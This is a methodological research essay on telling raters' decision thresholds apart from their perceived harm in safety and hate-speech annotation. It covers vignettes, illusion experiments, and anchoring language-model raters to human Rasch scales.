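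Sparse ratings are another problem. Gürkan and Suchow point out that the standard theory treats every item separately, so ratings of one item can't inform estimates for a similar one. Their version predicts the consensus from a neural network's numerical representations of the items. They tested it on judgments of risks, food, leadership, faces and humour, and found that it worked even with sparse data. A similar approach could help with DIVE, but only if the network represents whatever feature the groups disagree about. If it represented a coded slur and harmless slang in similar ways, the model would tend to predict similar ratings for both and could miss the disagreement.

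## Telling a lower threshold from a higher perceived harm

Tests for item-specific shifts compare a group's reactions to different items, so they can't explain why the group flags more items overall. Its members may have a lower decision threshold, or they may perceive every item as more harmful. A short proof shows that no number of ratings can distinguish between these explanations.

### Why the ratings fit both explanations

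Suppose that item n has harm θₙ and that members of group g perceive it as θₙ + u_g, where u_g is a uniform perceived-harm shift. If their threshold is b_g, then

logit P(flag) = (θₙ + u_g) − b_g = θₙ + (u_g − b_g)

Adding the same constant to u_g and b_g doesn't change the difference between them, so every item keeps the same probability of being flagged. Any set of ratings is therefore exactly as likely as before. The four rows for group B in the next table show different explanations of the same ratings.

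| Invented example | Shift u | Threshold b | u − b | Flags at θ = −1 | At θ = 0 | At θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Group B, lower threshold | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 45% | 69% | 86% |
| Group B, more perceived harm | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 45% | 69% | 86% |
| Group B, much more perceived harm, higher threshold | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 45% | 69% | 86% |
| Group B, less perceived harm, much lower threshold | −0.4 | −1.2 | 0.8 | 45% | 69% | 86% |

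A graded scale doesn't help, because all of its thresholds can shift by the same constant. Rater slopes don't help either, since they multiply the whole difference. A Bayesian model gives separate estimates of u and b, but its priors determine how the gap is split between them. If the priors for u and b are normal, centred on zero and equally wide, the model assigns half of the 0.8-logit gap to each. Doubling the prior standard deviation of u raises its share to 0.64 logits.

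The argument also holds without a logistic curve. In the notation of Mishra and colleagues, rater j perceives item i as fⱼ(Vᵢ) and gives a score of at least k with probability Mⱼₖ(fⱼ(Vᵢ)). For any strictly increasing function h, replacing the perception function with h(fⱼ(Vᵢ)) and undoing h inside the response function leaves these probabilities unchanged. For example, h could add a constant, which shifts all the perceived levels of harm equally, or it could compress them, which brings them closer together.

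Because of the same ambiguity, ratings show item-specific shifts only relative to a group's average shift, which depends on the items in the set. Suppose the gap between the groups is 1.2 logits on race items and 0.4 on the rest. If half the items are about race, the average gap is 0.8, so group B seems to see 0.4 logits more harm than usual in race items and 0.4 less in the others. If only a tenth are about race, the average gap is 0.48, and those figures become 0.72 more and 0.08 less. The difference between topics is 0.8 logits in both cases, so it is the safer result to report.

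A low slope is ambiguous too. Suppose perceived harm is mθ plus noise with standard deviation σ, and the rater's threshold varies from item to item with standard deviation ω. A probit model then estimates the slope as

m / √(σ² + ω²)

A slope of 0.5 could come from compressed perception (m = 0.5, σ = 1, ω = 0), noisy perception (m = 1, σ = 2, ω = 0) or an unstable threshold (m = 1, σ = 1, ω = 1.73). *Decision noise* (2008) proposes that an unstable threshold explains results that seem to violate signal detection theory.

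### Visual illusions and the criterion

Vision researchers have argued about the same problem for decades. In 2015, Witt, Taylor and colleagues showed in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* that a change in perception can shift the criterion c without altering d′. Many researchers had assumed that a change in c alone must reflect a decision. The paper's example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer when the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter when they point inwards.

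The paper's simulated observers judged whether a line was long (7 cm) or short (5 cm). Perceived length varied with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm, and the observers answered "long" whenever it exceeded 6 cm. The table gives the rates this model implies when outward tails add 0.8 cm to the perceived length of both lines, as in the paper's diagrams, and when the observer lowers the criterion by 0.8 cm.

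| Calculated from the model | Long lines called long | Short lines called long | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No illusion, criterion at 6 cm | 80% | 20% | 1.67 | 0 |
| Both lines look 0.8 cm longer | 93% | 43% | 1.67 | −0.67 |
| Criterion at 5.2 cm | 93% | 43% | 1.67 | −0.67 |

The illusion is perceptual by construction, but it appears entirely in c because both lines' apparent lengths change by the same amount. If outward tails instead made each line look 13% longer, d′ would rise to 1.88, because the 7 cm line would gain more apparent length than the 5 cm line. Similarly, a group that perceives every harm as proportionally greater would look more sensitive as well as stricter.

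Witt and colleagues make an exception for experiments in which the signal is absent on some trials, such as a faint light that sometimes doesn't appear. A perceptual effect can then change only the trials with a light, so it will raise or lower d′. It also changes c as usually calculated, because raising the signal's mean by 1 moves the midpoint, and therefore c, by 0.5. Their claim that c reflects only decisions in these experiments therefore isn't quite right, although the threshold measured from the noise distribution, −z(F), doesn't change. Harm ratings rarely qualify for the exception, because a reply with a harmless reference label still has content that a rater might find objectionable. Replies that nobody could object to would qualify, but raters would hardly ever flag them, so they would be of little use for measuring thresholds.

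Researchers still label changes in c as response bias, as *Bayesian Causal Inference Accounts for Multisensory Filling-In at the Blind Spot* does for an experiment in which the number of beeps changed how many flashes people reported. Others have looked for evidence beyond a single set of yes/no answers. *Defending subjective inflation*, which discusses the argument of Witt and colleagues, points to effects that persist when observers learn after each trial whether they were right. A mistake that someone keeps making despite this feedback is more likely to have a perceptual cause.

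Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner (2019), in *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*, separated the two biases by changing the instructions. Participants judged whether a tilted pattern pointed up or down relative to an imagined reference, which was sometimes on the right and sometimes on the left. Switching sides reversed the correct key for the same tilt. A preference for the "up" key would therefore shift the reported tilt in opposite directions under the two instructions, while a distorted perception of tilt would shift it in the same direction. Of 32 participants, 30 had a significant sensory bias and 15 had a significant decisional bias. In the first experiment, the sensory biases were on average about three times as large as the decisional ones.

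An annotation project could copy this by asking some raters whether a reply is harmful and others whether it is acceptable. That would expose a habit of answering yes, but it would not separate strictness from perceived harm, because a strict rater and a rater who sees more harm would both call a borderline reply harmful under one wording and unacceptable under the other. Linares and colleagues faced a similar objection, that participants might favour clockwise answers whichever key they had to press. They added a task in which participants judged only whether the pattern lined up with the reference, and its estimates of sensory bias correlated at 0.81 with the original ones. A comparable check for harm would need a question other than whether something is harmful enough to flag.

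### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers developed a method for this problem because people in different countries use answers such as "some" and "a lot" differently. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked people how much say they had in government, then asked the same question about several fictional people. One of them, Moses, lacks clean drinking water, cannot vote, believes nobody in government cares and suffers in silence. Every respondent reads the same description, so King and colleagues attribute differences in ratings of Moses to how respondents use the answers.

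The researchers tested the method on 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico. In the raw answers, the Mexican respondents reported having less say in government than the Chinese respondents did, although Mexico had recently voted out its ruling party. Comparing each person's self-rating with their ratings of the fictional people reversed the order. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of Moses, one of the fictional people.

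The correction requires two assumptions. Response consistency means that a person applies the same thresholds to the vignettes as to the thing the researcher wants to measure, so b_g is the same for both. Vignette equivalence means that everyone perceives the level described in a vignette in the same way, apart from random error, so u_g is zero for the vignettes.

Safety raters judge chatbot replies rather than themselves, so their vignettes would be extra items to rate. Surveys of political experts already use vignettes this way. De la Cerda describes one in which every expert rates the same hypothetical parties, because experts otherwise rate only the parties of their own country. A safety vignette could describe a reply and its consequences. For example, it could say that someone followed a chatbot's advice, took twice the safe dose of a painkiller and spent two nights in hospital.

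No published study appears to have used anchoring vignettes with toxicity or AI safety ratings. The next table shows how the calculation would work. Group B flags chatbot replies more often than group A, with a raw gap of 0.8 logits. Both groups also rate three vignettes. For simplicity, the example assumes that all the replies are equally harmful.

| Invented example | Group A flags | Group B flags | Gap (logits) |
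|---|---|---|---|
| Mild vignette | 20% | 31% | 0.6 |
| Middling vignette | 50% | 65% | 0.6 |
| Severe vignette | 80% | 88% | 0.6 |
| Chatbot replies | 30% | 49% | 0.8 |
| Chatbot replies, after anchoring | 30% | 34% | 0.2 |

If both groups perceive the vignettes alike, the 0.6-logit gap on them must come from thresholds. If each group keeps its threshold when rating the replies, thresholds also account for 0.6 of the raw 0.8-logit gap there. The remaining 0.2 is extra harm that group B perceives in the replies. With group A's threshold, group B would flag 34% of the replies rather than 49%.

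The data fit other divisions just as well. Suppose group B sees e logits more harm in the vignettes than group A does, and the difference in strictness between the groups is r logits larger for replies than for vignettes. The difference in perceived harm in the replies is then

0.2 + e − r

If e is 0.6 and r is 0, the thresholds are identical and the whole 0.8 is perceived harm. This could happen if members of group B had been turned away by hospitals more often and so pictured a worse outcome. If e is 0 and r is 0.2, the whole gap comes from thresholds, which could happen if group B held chatbots to a higher standard than the people or events in the vignettes. The flags are the same in all these cases, so anchoring shifts the disagreement from the replies to the vignettes, where it may be easier to settle.

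The remaining 0.2 is also subject to sampling error. If the raw gap and the vignette gap each have a standard error of 0.2, and their errors correlate at 0.7 because the same raters produced both, the 95% interval for the remaining 0.2 runs from −0.10 to 0.50. Under the two assumptions, the study would then be good evidence that thresholds shifted but weak evidence that perceived harm did.

One vignette is enough to correct a uniform shift, but correcting compression takes at least two. King and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified formula in which y is a person's rating of the target and z₁ and z₂ are the person's ratings of a low and a high vignette:

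adjusted position = (y − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁)

A rater who scores two vignettes at 1 and 3 and a reply at 2 places the reply halfway between the vignettes. So does a rater who scores the vignettes at 1.5 and 2.5 and the reply at 2, although this rater uses half as much of the scale. The formula ignores noise, but the full statistical model allows for it. That model also lets researchers save money by showing the vignettes to only a random part of the sample.

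### How well vignettes have worked

The largest tests of the two assumptions come from health surveys. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research*, Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues (2015) examined vignettes about pain, sleep, memory and other aspects of health in surveys of 52,388 people in ten countries. About a quarter of them rated the vignettes for any given aspect. The share of people who put an aspect's five vignettes in the intended order, with ties counted as correct, ranged from 44% for sleep to 70% for mobility. In a separate US survey with only three vignettes per series, it ranged from 71% to 91%.

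Ranking the vignettes in the correct order doesn't prove equivalence, because one group could still see all of them as worse than another group does. The paper's stricter test fixes one vignette at the same position for everyone and checks whether groups place the others at the same distances from it. The groups differed in every series. Samples this large can make trivial differences statistically significant, but the differences between countries were substantial.

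Even this test cannot detect a uniform shift. If one country perceives every pain vignette as half a unit worse, the distances between the vignettes are unchanged and the vignettes pass. Fixing one vignette has the same effect as setting u_g to zero for it, so the test has the original problem too.

The evidence on response consistency is mixed. For vision and mobility, Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues compared thresholds estimated from vignettes with those estimated from measures such as eye tests and timed walks, and found the results encouraging. They also cite an earlier study that rejected the assumption, and interviews suggesting that young people use a different scale for themselves because they think they have a higher threshold for minor ailments.

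Concrete descriptions should help. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues cite a study of Irish students that described drinkers by the number of drinks they had in a night and asked whether that was mild, moderate or excessive. Physical and financial harms have similar units, such as days in hospital or money lost. A slur or a demeaning stereotype has no such unit, and groups are most likely to perceive this kind of content differently. Vignettes are therefore likely to work worst for the gaps between groups that most need explaining. An analyst could still anchor the ratings with medical vignettes, but only by assuming that raters apply the same threshold to an insult as to an overdose.

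### Payoffs, rules and the share of harmful items

Another approach is to change something that should affect only decisions. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2023), in *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*, also used lines to test this. On each trial, observers saw a line and then learned whether to judge if it was longer than a reference or to reproduce its length. The researchers biased the judgments by using the Müller-Lyer illusion, penalizing one type of error, or making long or short lines more common.

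| Effect of the manipulation (Cohen's d) | Judgments | Reproduced length |
|---|---|---|
| Müller-Lyer illusion | 0.67 | 1.29 |
| Share of long and short lines | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Penalties | 1.08 | −0.12 |

The penalties and the mix of lines changed observers' answers but had no effect that the test could detect on what they saw. This supports using payoffs to move thresholds, at least for line lengths. Harm ratings have no equivalent of the reproduction task, in which observers avoid the illusion by reproducing the line without tails. A rater who looks for an equally harmful reply perceives both replies in the same way, so a uniform shift in perceived harm cancels out.

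In follow-up experiments, Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues also looked at response times. Penalties and uneven mixes biased fast answers most, while the illusion biased fast and slow answers about equally. They conclude that fitting a drift-diffusion model to response times is not enough by itself to identify the cause. In annotation, reading time would add variation that the line task doesn't have.

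Payoffs give limited information about a gap between groups. If a penalty for misses lowers both groups' thresholds by 0.5, the gap stays the same. To learn anything about the gap, the researcher has to bring the groups to the same threshold, for example by paying everyone for matching a reference label and telling them after each item whether they did. But this feedback can also close a gap that came from perception. If every item looks 0.8 logits worse to group B, its members will find that they flag too much and raise their threshold until they match the labels. A gap that remains after the feedback is better evidence of a perceptual difference, provided that raters are trying to earn the money and not overriding labels they think are wrong.

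Written rules have the same weakness, and they can also change perception. Raters who read a guideline that lists "lynching tree" as a racist reference learn both what the phrase means and that it counts as a violation. The guideline experiment by Röttger and colleagues was too small to support strong conclusions about gaps between demographic groups. A better experiment would separate meanings from rules by giving a random half of the raters in each group a glossary that explains references without judging them. Half of the raters with the glossary and half of those without it would then receive a rule about how serious a harm must be before they flag it. If the glossary narrows the gap, some raters had probably missed the meaning of some references. If only the rule narrows it, different thresholds are the likelier cause, although raters may still be using the rule to offset a difference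 in perception. The glossary could also lead raters to think that the researchers take the listed phrases seriously, which might lower their thresholds.

In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people dots that ranged from purple to blue. When blue dots became rare, people began calling purple dots blue. The same happened with threatening faces and unethical research proposals. With the dots, it happened even when the researchers warned participants about the effect or paid them to resist it. The cost-based criterion predicts the opposite, since a rater should need more evidence to flag an item when harm is rare. In the study by Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues, participants knew the proportions and did lean towards the more common answer, as the criterion predicts.

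The dots experiment doesn't show whether people saw the purple dots differently or widened their use of the word "blue", because both produce the same answers. Its results do suggest that comparing groups that have rated different mixes of items can be misleading. If a chatbot improves between two rounds of annotation, raters in the second round may flag milder replies and so look stricter than raters in the first.

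Prevalence is most useful for testing whether group B flags more because its members expect more items to be harmful. If that is the reason, telling both groups the true share of harmful items should narrow the gap, provided that raters believe the figure and have the same idea of what it counts. DICES, DIVE and Measuring Hate Speech didn't randomly vary payoffs, rules or prevalence between raters, so none of them allows these tests.

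### Pairwise comparisons and repeated ratings

Asking which of two items is more harmful removes the decision threshold. If a group perceives items i and k as θᵢ + uᵢ and θₖ + uₖ, then

logit P(i chosen over k) = (θᵢ + uᵢ) − (θₖ + uₖ)

Vision researchers use forced choices for the same reason. *Susceptibility to Ebbinghaus and Müller-Lyer illusions in autistic children* warns that reported differences in how strongly autistic and non-autistic people see illusions may be differences in criterion, and describes a forced-choice method intended to avoid this problem.

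A uniform shift in perceived harm cancels out of a pairwise comparison, as the threshold does, because it adds the same amount to both items. Pairwise judgments between chatbot replies can therefore show that a group sees extra harm in some replies, but not that it sees the same extra harm in all of them. Comparing a reply with a vignette can detect a uniform shift across replies if both groups perceive the vignette alike, because any difference in how often they choose the reply must then come from how they perceive the reply. This requires vignette equivalence but not response consistency, because raters apply no threshold to either item.

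In the invented example, if group A finds a reply exactly as harmful as a vignette, it chooses the reply as more harmful 50% of the time. Group B, which sees 0.2 logits more harm in the reply, chooses it 55% of the time. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 1,600 comparisons per group, and more to account for repeated answers from the same people. If group B also saw 0.2 logits more harm in the vignette, it would choose the reply 50% of the time and the comparisons would not reveal the shift.

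Comparisons also discard information about where raters set their thresholds, which a developer may want. *Who's afraid of response bias?* argues, in the context of consciousness research, that a fixation on avoiding criterion effects can itself be misleading. In safety work, the threshold is often part of what a developer is trying to learn, since two groups may agree perfectly about which replies are worse but disagree about which ones a chatbot should never give.

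Repeating items can't separate a threshold from a uniform shift, because either would carry over to the second rating. Nor can it separate noise from compressed perception. A rater who flags an item with 70% probability each time will change their answer on 42% of repeats, whichever of the two causes the uncertainty. Repeats can only separate this kind of uncertainty from a stable but unusual ordering, and only if raters don't remember their earlier answers.

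### Predicting other people's ratings

Vicarious annotation asks raters how they think someone else would judge an item. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) applies it to 2,338 YouTube comments. Raters judged whether each comment offended them and predicted the reactions of people with other political affiliations. The paper measures how much raters within each party agree and how well one party's predictions match another party's own answers. Weerasooriya and colleagues, who introduced the dataset in 2023, concluded that people could not reliably predict how raters with other political leanings would respond.

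If White raters could predict which conversations Black raters flag but did not flag those conversations themselves, they would probably have noticed what the Black raters object to. The disagreement would then be about how much it matters. Poor predictions are harder to interpret, because a rater may have missed the harm or may know little about the other group. Accurate predictions can also mislead, because a rater who assumes that Black people object to anything about race could predict many of their flags without understanding the references in the conversations.

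Only the pattern across items helps distinguish a lower threshold from a higher perceived harm. If one group underpredicts another's flag rate by 10 percentage points on every kind of item, it may be underestimating how much harm the other group sees or overestimating how much harm that group tolerates.

In the image-safety ratings of Rastogi and colleagues, raters answered a less specific version of the question, scoring harm to themselves and then harm to others. If Black and White raters had the same people in mind as "others" and held the same beliefs about them, and if each group used the scale the same way for both questions, the 0.19-point gap in harm to others would measure a difference in scale use. Subtracting it from the 0.39-point gap in harm to oneself would leave 0.20 points of extra perceived harm. For women and men, the same calculation would leave 0.13 of a 0.21-point gap.

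These are the two vignette assumptions in another form, and both are doubtful here. People tend to assume that others share their reactions, so some of the 0.19 may be harm that raters perceived themselves and projected onto others. Black raters may also have thought mainly of other Black people. Either error would make the subtraction remove too much. It would remove too little if Black raters had a lower threshold for harm to themselves but not for harm to others.

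### Asking raters to explain

Interviews can uncover differences that no rating scale records. Two people might mark the conversation about the lynching tree as safe for different reasons. One may have thought the phrase named a local landmark. The other may have recognised the reference but found the chatbot's cheerful reply stupid rather than unsafe. The first perceived less harm, while the second may have perceived the harm and applied a higher threshold. A factual question, such as what the phrase refers to, would distinguish them better than asking whether the conversation seemed harmful. It should come after the rating, since asking it earlier would draw attention to the phrase.

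Even an honest answer about perception depends on a threshold. Schmidt criticises experiments that take "I did not see it" as proof that a person saw nothing, because people need a criterion for what counts as seeing. Likewise, a rater who reports no harm in a reply may have felt slight unease and judged it too small to mention. People also make up reasons afterwards, and they may give more cautious ones to an interviewer from another group.

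Interviews are most convincing when they suggest an explanation that the researcher can then test. Suppose interviews show that several White raters do not know a slur. The researcher can give a glossary to a random half of the next sample, and White raters who receive it should flag items containing the slur more often, but not other items. If their thresholds had dropped generally, they would flag the other items more often too.

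## Placing language-model raters on the human scale

Language models now supply many harm labels. When a model flags items at a different rate than people do, the possible causes are the same as when two groups of people differ. Models are easier to experiment on, because a researcher can have the same model rate the same items again under different instructions.

### Anchoring

A Rasch model fitted only to language models' ratings can't show whether they flag more than people do, because its zero point is the average language model. Anchoring fixes this. The analyst first fits a many-facet Rasch model to human ratings, which gives a harm score for each comment and a difficulty for each question. The analyst then holds those values fixed and fits the Rasch model to the language models' ratings, estimating only each language model's severity parameter (a higher value means it flags less) and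 the category thresholds.

The fixed values reflect any blind spots the human raters shared. Measuring Hate Speech used Mechanical Turk workers in 2019. If most of them missed a coded slur, a model that recognised it would appear to flag too readily.

Anchoring also gives every rater the same slope, so a model that is as strict as people but more sensitive can look stricter or more lenient, depending on which comments it rates.

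### Nine models on the hate speech scale

Sachdeva and Boudol anchored nine models from eight developers to the human scale of Measuring Hate Speech. The models answered the corpus's ten questions about 70 reference comments, each of which more than 200 people had rated. All nine had lower severity parameters than the median human, so they flagged comments as hateful more readily. The gap ranged from 0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to more than 1 logit for Llama 3.3 70B. These gaps multiply the odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent answers by about 1.2 and at least 2.7, respectively.

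Across 33 models, severity correlated at 0.52 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability. More capable models flagged less, which brought them closer to the median human. The 95% interval is wide, about 0.22 to 0.73, and was calculated as if models from the same developer were independent. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that changes in training over time, the spread of reasoning models, or better judgment of nuance could explain the pattern.

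A single severity parameter hides differences between questions. When Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each pairing of model and question, 30 of the 90 terms were significant. Every model was more likely than its overall severity predicted to say that a comment contained hate speech. Most were less likely than predicted to say that a comment dehumanised its target, called for violence or called for genocide.

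Two comments illustrate this. One used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language, and 65% of people but only two of the nine models rated it dehumanising. The other described violence against disabled people. Nearly all the people and models rated it violent, but 75% of people and only one model rated it genocidal. Sachdeva and Boudol think that models take the severe questions more literally, while applying "hate speech" to almost any negative language near a mention of an identity group. They suspect that safety training causes this broad use of "hate speech".

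The models' thresholds also varied with the group a comment targeted. This analysis used 5,990 comments, each rated by at least four people, and 14 target groups. Of the 126 terms, one for each pair of model and target group, 82 were significant. All nine models had lower thresholds for comments about Muslims, and most did for comments about Jewish people. Thresholds for comments about gay people were generally higher. For comments about Black people, the less capable models had lower thresholds and the more capable ones generally had higher thresholds.

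These terms measure departures from the human scores, which have their own biases. If the 2019 raters underrated hatred of Muslims, a model that rated it correctly would appear to overrate it. The significance tests also treat the human scores as exact, although some rest on only four people's ratings, so the count of 82 is probably too high.

### Question order

Sachdeva and Boudol also reversed the order of the questions, so that genocide came first and sentiment last. Most models then flagged less, but the change was significant only for the four models with the lowest capability scores. For those four, the odds of choosing the next more hateful answer were 1.31 to 1.84 times higher in the original order than in the reversed one.

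The largest effect, for GPT-OSS 120B, is about 0.61 logits. It would move that model's severity from −0.76 to about −0.15, slightly above GPT-5.4's original −0.18. A ranking of models by strictness can therefore depend on the prompt's layout. Giving the models one question at a time changed most severities by less than 0.2 logits, but it lowered MiniMax M2.5's by 0.63.

### Agreement without a working scale

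Developers often build the scale from model ratings alone. Sachdeva and Boudol tested the effect of this by fitting a Rasch model to only the nine language models' ratings. The resulting comment scores had a rank correlation of 0.916 with the human ones. The milder questions, such as those about respect and insult, were spaced much as they were on the human scale. But the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide lay much further apart, and the models endorsed them only for more extreme comments.

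Greater consistency could explain some of this. The models agreed with one another more than people did on nine of the ten questions, and less noisy raters stretch a Rasch scale. But stretching would have affected the mild questions too, and it can't change their order. The hate speech question moved down the order and dehumanisation moved up, so the models seem to have interpreted some questions differently from people.

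The five-point answer scales for the severe questions also did not work as intended. Each step up should require more harm than the last, but the estimated thresholds for dehumanisation, violence and genocide were in no consistent order, even though the models agreed well about violence (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758).

Raters can agree closely even when the thresholds between their answers are out of order. In an invented example, several models answer a three-point question. They nearly always choose "no" for mild comments and "yes" for severe ones, and seldom choose "unsure". Even for a comment halfway between, 45% of answers are "no", 10% are "unsure" and 45% are "yes". The threshold from "no" to "unsure" is therefore ln(45/10), or about 1.5, logits above that comment's position, and the threshold from "unsure" to "yes" is the same distance below it. The thresholds are in the wrong order,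 but agreement is high because few comments lie near the middle. The question works as a yes/no question, so treating its answers as degrees of harm would be a mistake.

### When models decide to act

Anchoring takes its harm scale from people. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied a different decision, whether to use a tool, for which they could calculate the scale by a rule. Each question in their test, FlipAct, describes a situation and a tool, and the model answers whether using the tool would be wise. The situation has a value v, with 0 as normal, and the tool changes it by m. The evidence for acting is how much closer to normal the tool brings the situation:

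E = |v| − |v + m|

A humidifier that adds 2 to a very dry room (v = −2) has a score of 2, so the right answer is yes. In a dangerously wet room (v = 3), the same humidifier has a score of −2. The model needs the same knowledge of humidifiers both times. Dong and colleagues then fitted each model's answers with the curve

logit P(yes) = a(E − τ)

The slope a is sensitivity and τ is the criterion. A positive τ means that the model says yes less often than it should.

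Among 44 open models tested on 1,880 questions, sensitivity generally rose with size within a family, from 0.34 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 0.58 for the 32-billion-parameter one. The criterion was well estimated for 21 models that answered without a reasoning step, and 18 of these were too reluctant to act. Size did not determine the criterion, since two 24-billion-parameter releases of Mistral-Small had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10.

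The curve fits only roughly. The models' yes-rate was about the same for actions that brought no improvement as for helpful ones, and it didn't rise with the size of the benefit. For nine of the 21 models, the yes-rate never reached one half, so τ is an extrapolation. Dong and colleagues therefore rely on the sign and rank of τ more than on its exact value.

Dong and colleagues moved the criterion by steering models, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it answers. On a separate test of when to call a tool, steering raised one Mistral model's call rate from 37% to 55%. They also moved the criterion by training four models to copy the answers of their own steered versions. All four became more likely to act, with no significant change in sensitivity, although the data could not rule out a meaningful change for two of them. Qwen3-8B's criterion fell from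 +2.33 to −2.11, while its slope rose from 0.47 to 0.55. Training on correct answers instead raised the slopes by about 0.5 to 1.2 and brought the criteria close to zero.

A model's criterion can partly reflect a preference for one answer word. When the question was changed to ask whether using the tool would be a mistake, "no" meant using it. This reversal showed that, for four of 16 models, apparent reluctance to use the tool was mostly a preference for answering "no". Most of the shift produced by the copying was likewise a shift towards answering "yes". A harm-rating project can run the same check by asking a model whether each reply is harmful and then whether it is acceptable.

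The method applies to harm rating better than the measured values do. A model's criterion on FlipAct barely correlated with its criterion on three of four other tests of when to act, so it is unlikely to predict when the model will call a reply harmful. There is also no rule for calculating the harm of a slur, so a harm scale has no equivalent of the fixed zero at which the right answer changes. Researchers can still compare two versions of a model on the same items, because the difference between their thresholds doesn't depend on where that zero is.

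Refusals are closer to harm judgments but not equivalent to them, because a model can recognise a harmful request and still answer it. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* compares eight kinds of system prompt in 13 models. All 13 refused more readily when the prompt emphasised refusing than when it emphasised answering (average c was 0.30 versus 0.55). More explicit instructions, with a default for uncertain cases, also lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ barely changed (2.36 to 2.41). Together with the question-order effects, these results suggest that anyone who reports a model's threshold should report the prompt too.

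### Prompting a model with a demographic identity

Some researchers instruct a model to answer as a member of a demographic group, hoping to replace raters who are expensive to recruit. The model could reproduce the group's threshold, its ordering of harms, both, or neither. Half the comments in the next table are about race.

| Invented example: extra readiness to flag, compared with all raters (logits) | Comments about race | Other comments |
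|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Persona with the right average threshold only | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Persona with the right ordering only | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Persona with neither | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In *From Self to Other*, Piot and Parapar (2026) tested personas on the Measuring Hate Speech dataset with three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Nemo 12B and Qwen 3 14B. They compared the agreement between two personas with the agreement between the corresponding groups of people. Nemo came closest to the human results, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 between its Black and White personas, against 0.76 between Black and White raters. It did poorly on politics, where kappa was 0.33 between its liberal and conservative personas and 0.81 between liberal and conservative raters.

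Personas can match the amount of human disagreement without disagreeing about the same comments. Nemo's personas agreed with actual raters no better than chance, with kappas between −0.10 and −0.02 against the group on the other side of each pair. Nemo had agreed moderately with people without a persona, so this drop is odd and may come from the prompts or from how the answers were coded. Either way, it is hard to accept Piot and Parapar's suggestion that Nemo may be the best calibrated choice for preserving group differences.

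Llama did better when its persona was asked to predict another group's reaction instead of giving its own. With a White persona, its kappa with Black raters rose from 0.17 when the persona gave its own judgment to 0.47 when it predicted theirs. But its agreement with the majority of all raters rose almost as much, from 0.15 to 0.43, so the prompt seems mainly to have improved its labels in general. Its predictions for Black and White raters also agreed with each other more than the two groups of people did (0.81 against 0.76), and Piot and Parapar warn that this may flatten real differences.

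Kappa depends on both raters' thresholds and how they order items, so average ratings are more informative about thresholds. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open models with human raters on five-point scales converted to 0–1. The table shows the results for offensive comments.

| Average offensiveness rating | People in the group, compared with all raters | Instruction-tuned models, change when given the identity |
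|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

Telling the models to answer as a Black person moved their ratings in the right direction but about 50% too far. Women rated almost exactly like everyone else, yet the models became noticeably stricter when told to answer as a woman. The Black identity also made the models' ratings less like those of Black raters, lowering their similarity score by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. The more an identity raised a model's offensiveness ratings, the more it lowered the similarity score (a correlation of −0.93).

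Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that identity prompts shift ratings rather than perspectives. The prompts act more like a change in the model's threshold than a change in how it orders comments, and the new threshold is often wrong. But averages can't rule out a change in ordering, because a large change on a few comments can produce the same average as a small change on all of them. Larger models were no better at adopting an identity, at least up to 70 billion parameters.

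*Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024), an older study of individual conversations, found a similar pattern when it compared GPT-4 with 112 DICES-350 raters. GPT-4's yes/no ratings correlated at 0.59 with the raters' average, better than the median rater's 0.51. But its predictions of which of two racial groups would find a conversation less safe had almost no correlation with the real differences. When prompts named a group, GPT-4 mostly gave the same ratings as usual. GPT-4 is long out of date, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

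GPT-4 also ranked the conversations differently than human raters did. Of 27 conversations that GPT-4 rated safe and most human raters rated unsafe, 17 contained advice on matters such as health or money. Of 21 that GPT-4 rated unsafe and most human raters rated safe, 15 involved bias or stereotypes. A single severity parameter would have averaged these two differences.

More recent results are mixed. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) reports that personas agreed closely with one another, did not match the people they were meant to represent, and flagged too much content regardless of the identity assigned. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025) also found that personas' biases differed markedly from people's. In the image-safety ratings of Rastogi and colleagues, naming a demographic group in the prompt raised a small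 Gemma model's rank correlation with that group from 0.024 to 0.23. Because rank correlation depends mostly on ordering, this is some evidence of improvement, though the researchers call it small and inconsistent. A better test would check whether ratings prompted for one group, such as Asian women, match that group more closely than they match everyone else.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) introduces a test of whether a model preserves the judgments a pool of annotators share. On DICES-350, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two versions of GPT-5.6 and the much smaller Gemma 3 12B all passed against the whole pool. When the researchers tested 13 demographic groups separately, only Gemma passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latine raters. The test measures agreement, so a model could fail because it uses a different threshold or because it orders the items differently. An analyst could find out which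 by anchoring the models to the human scale and comparing their severity, overall and by topic, with that of the Latine raters.

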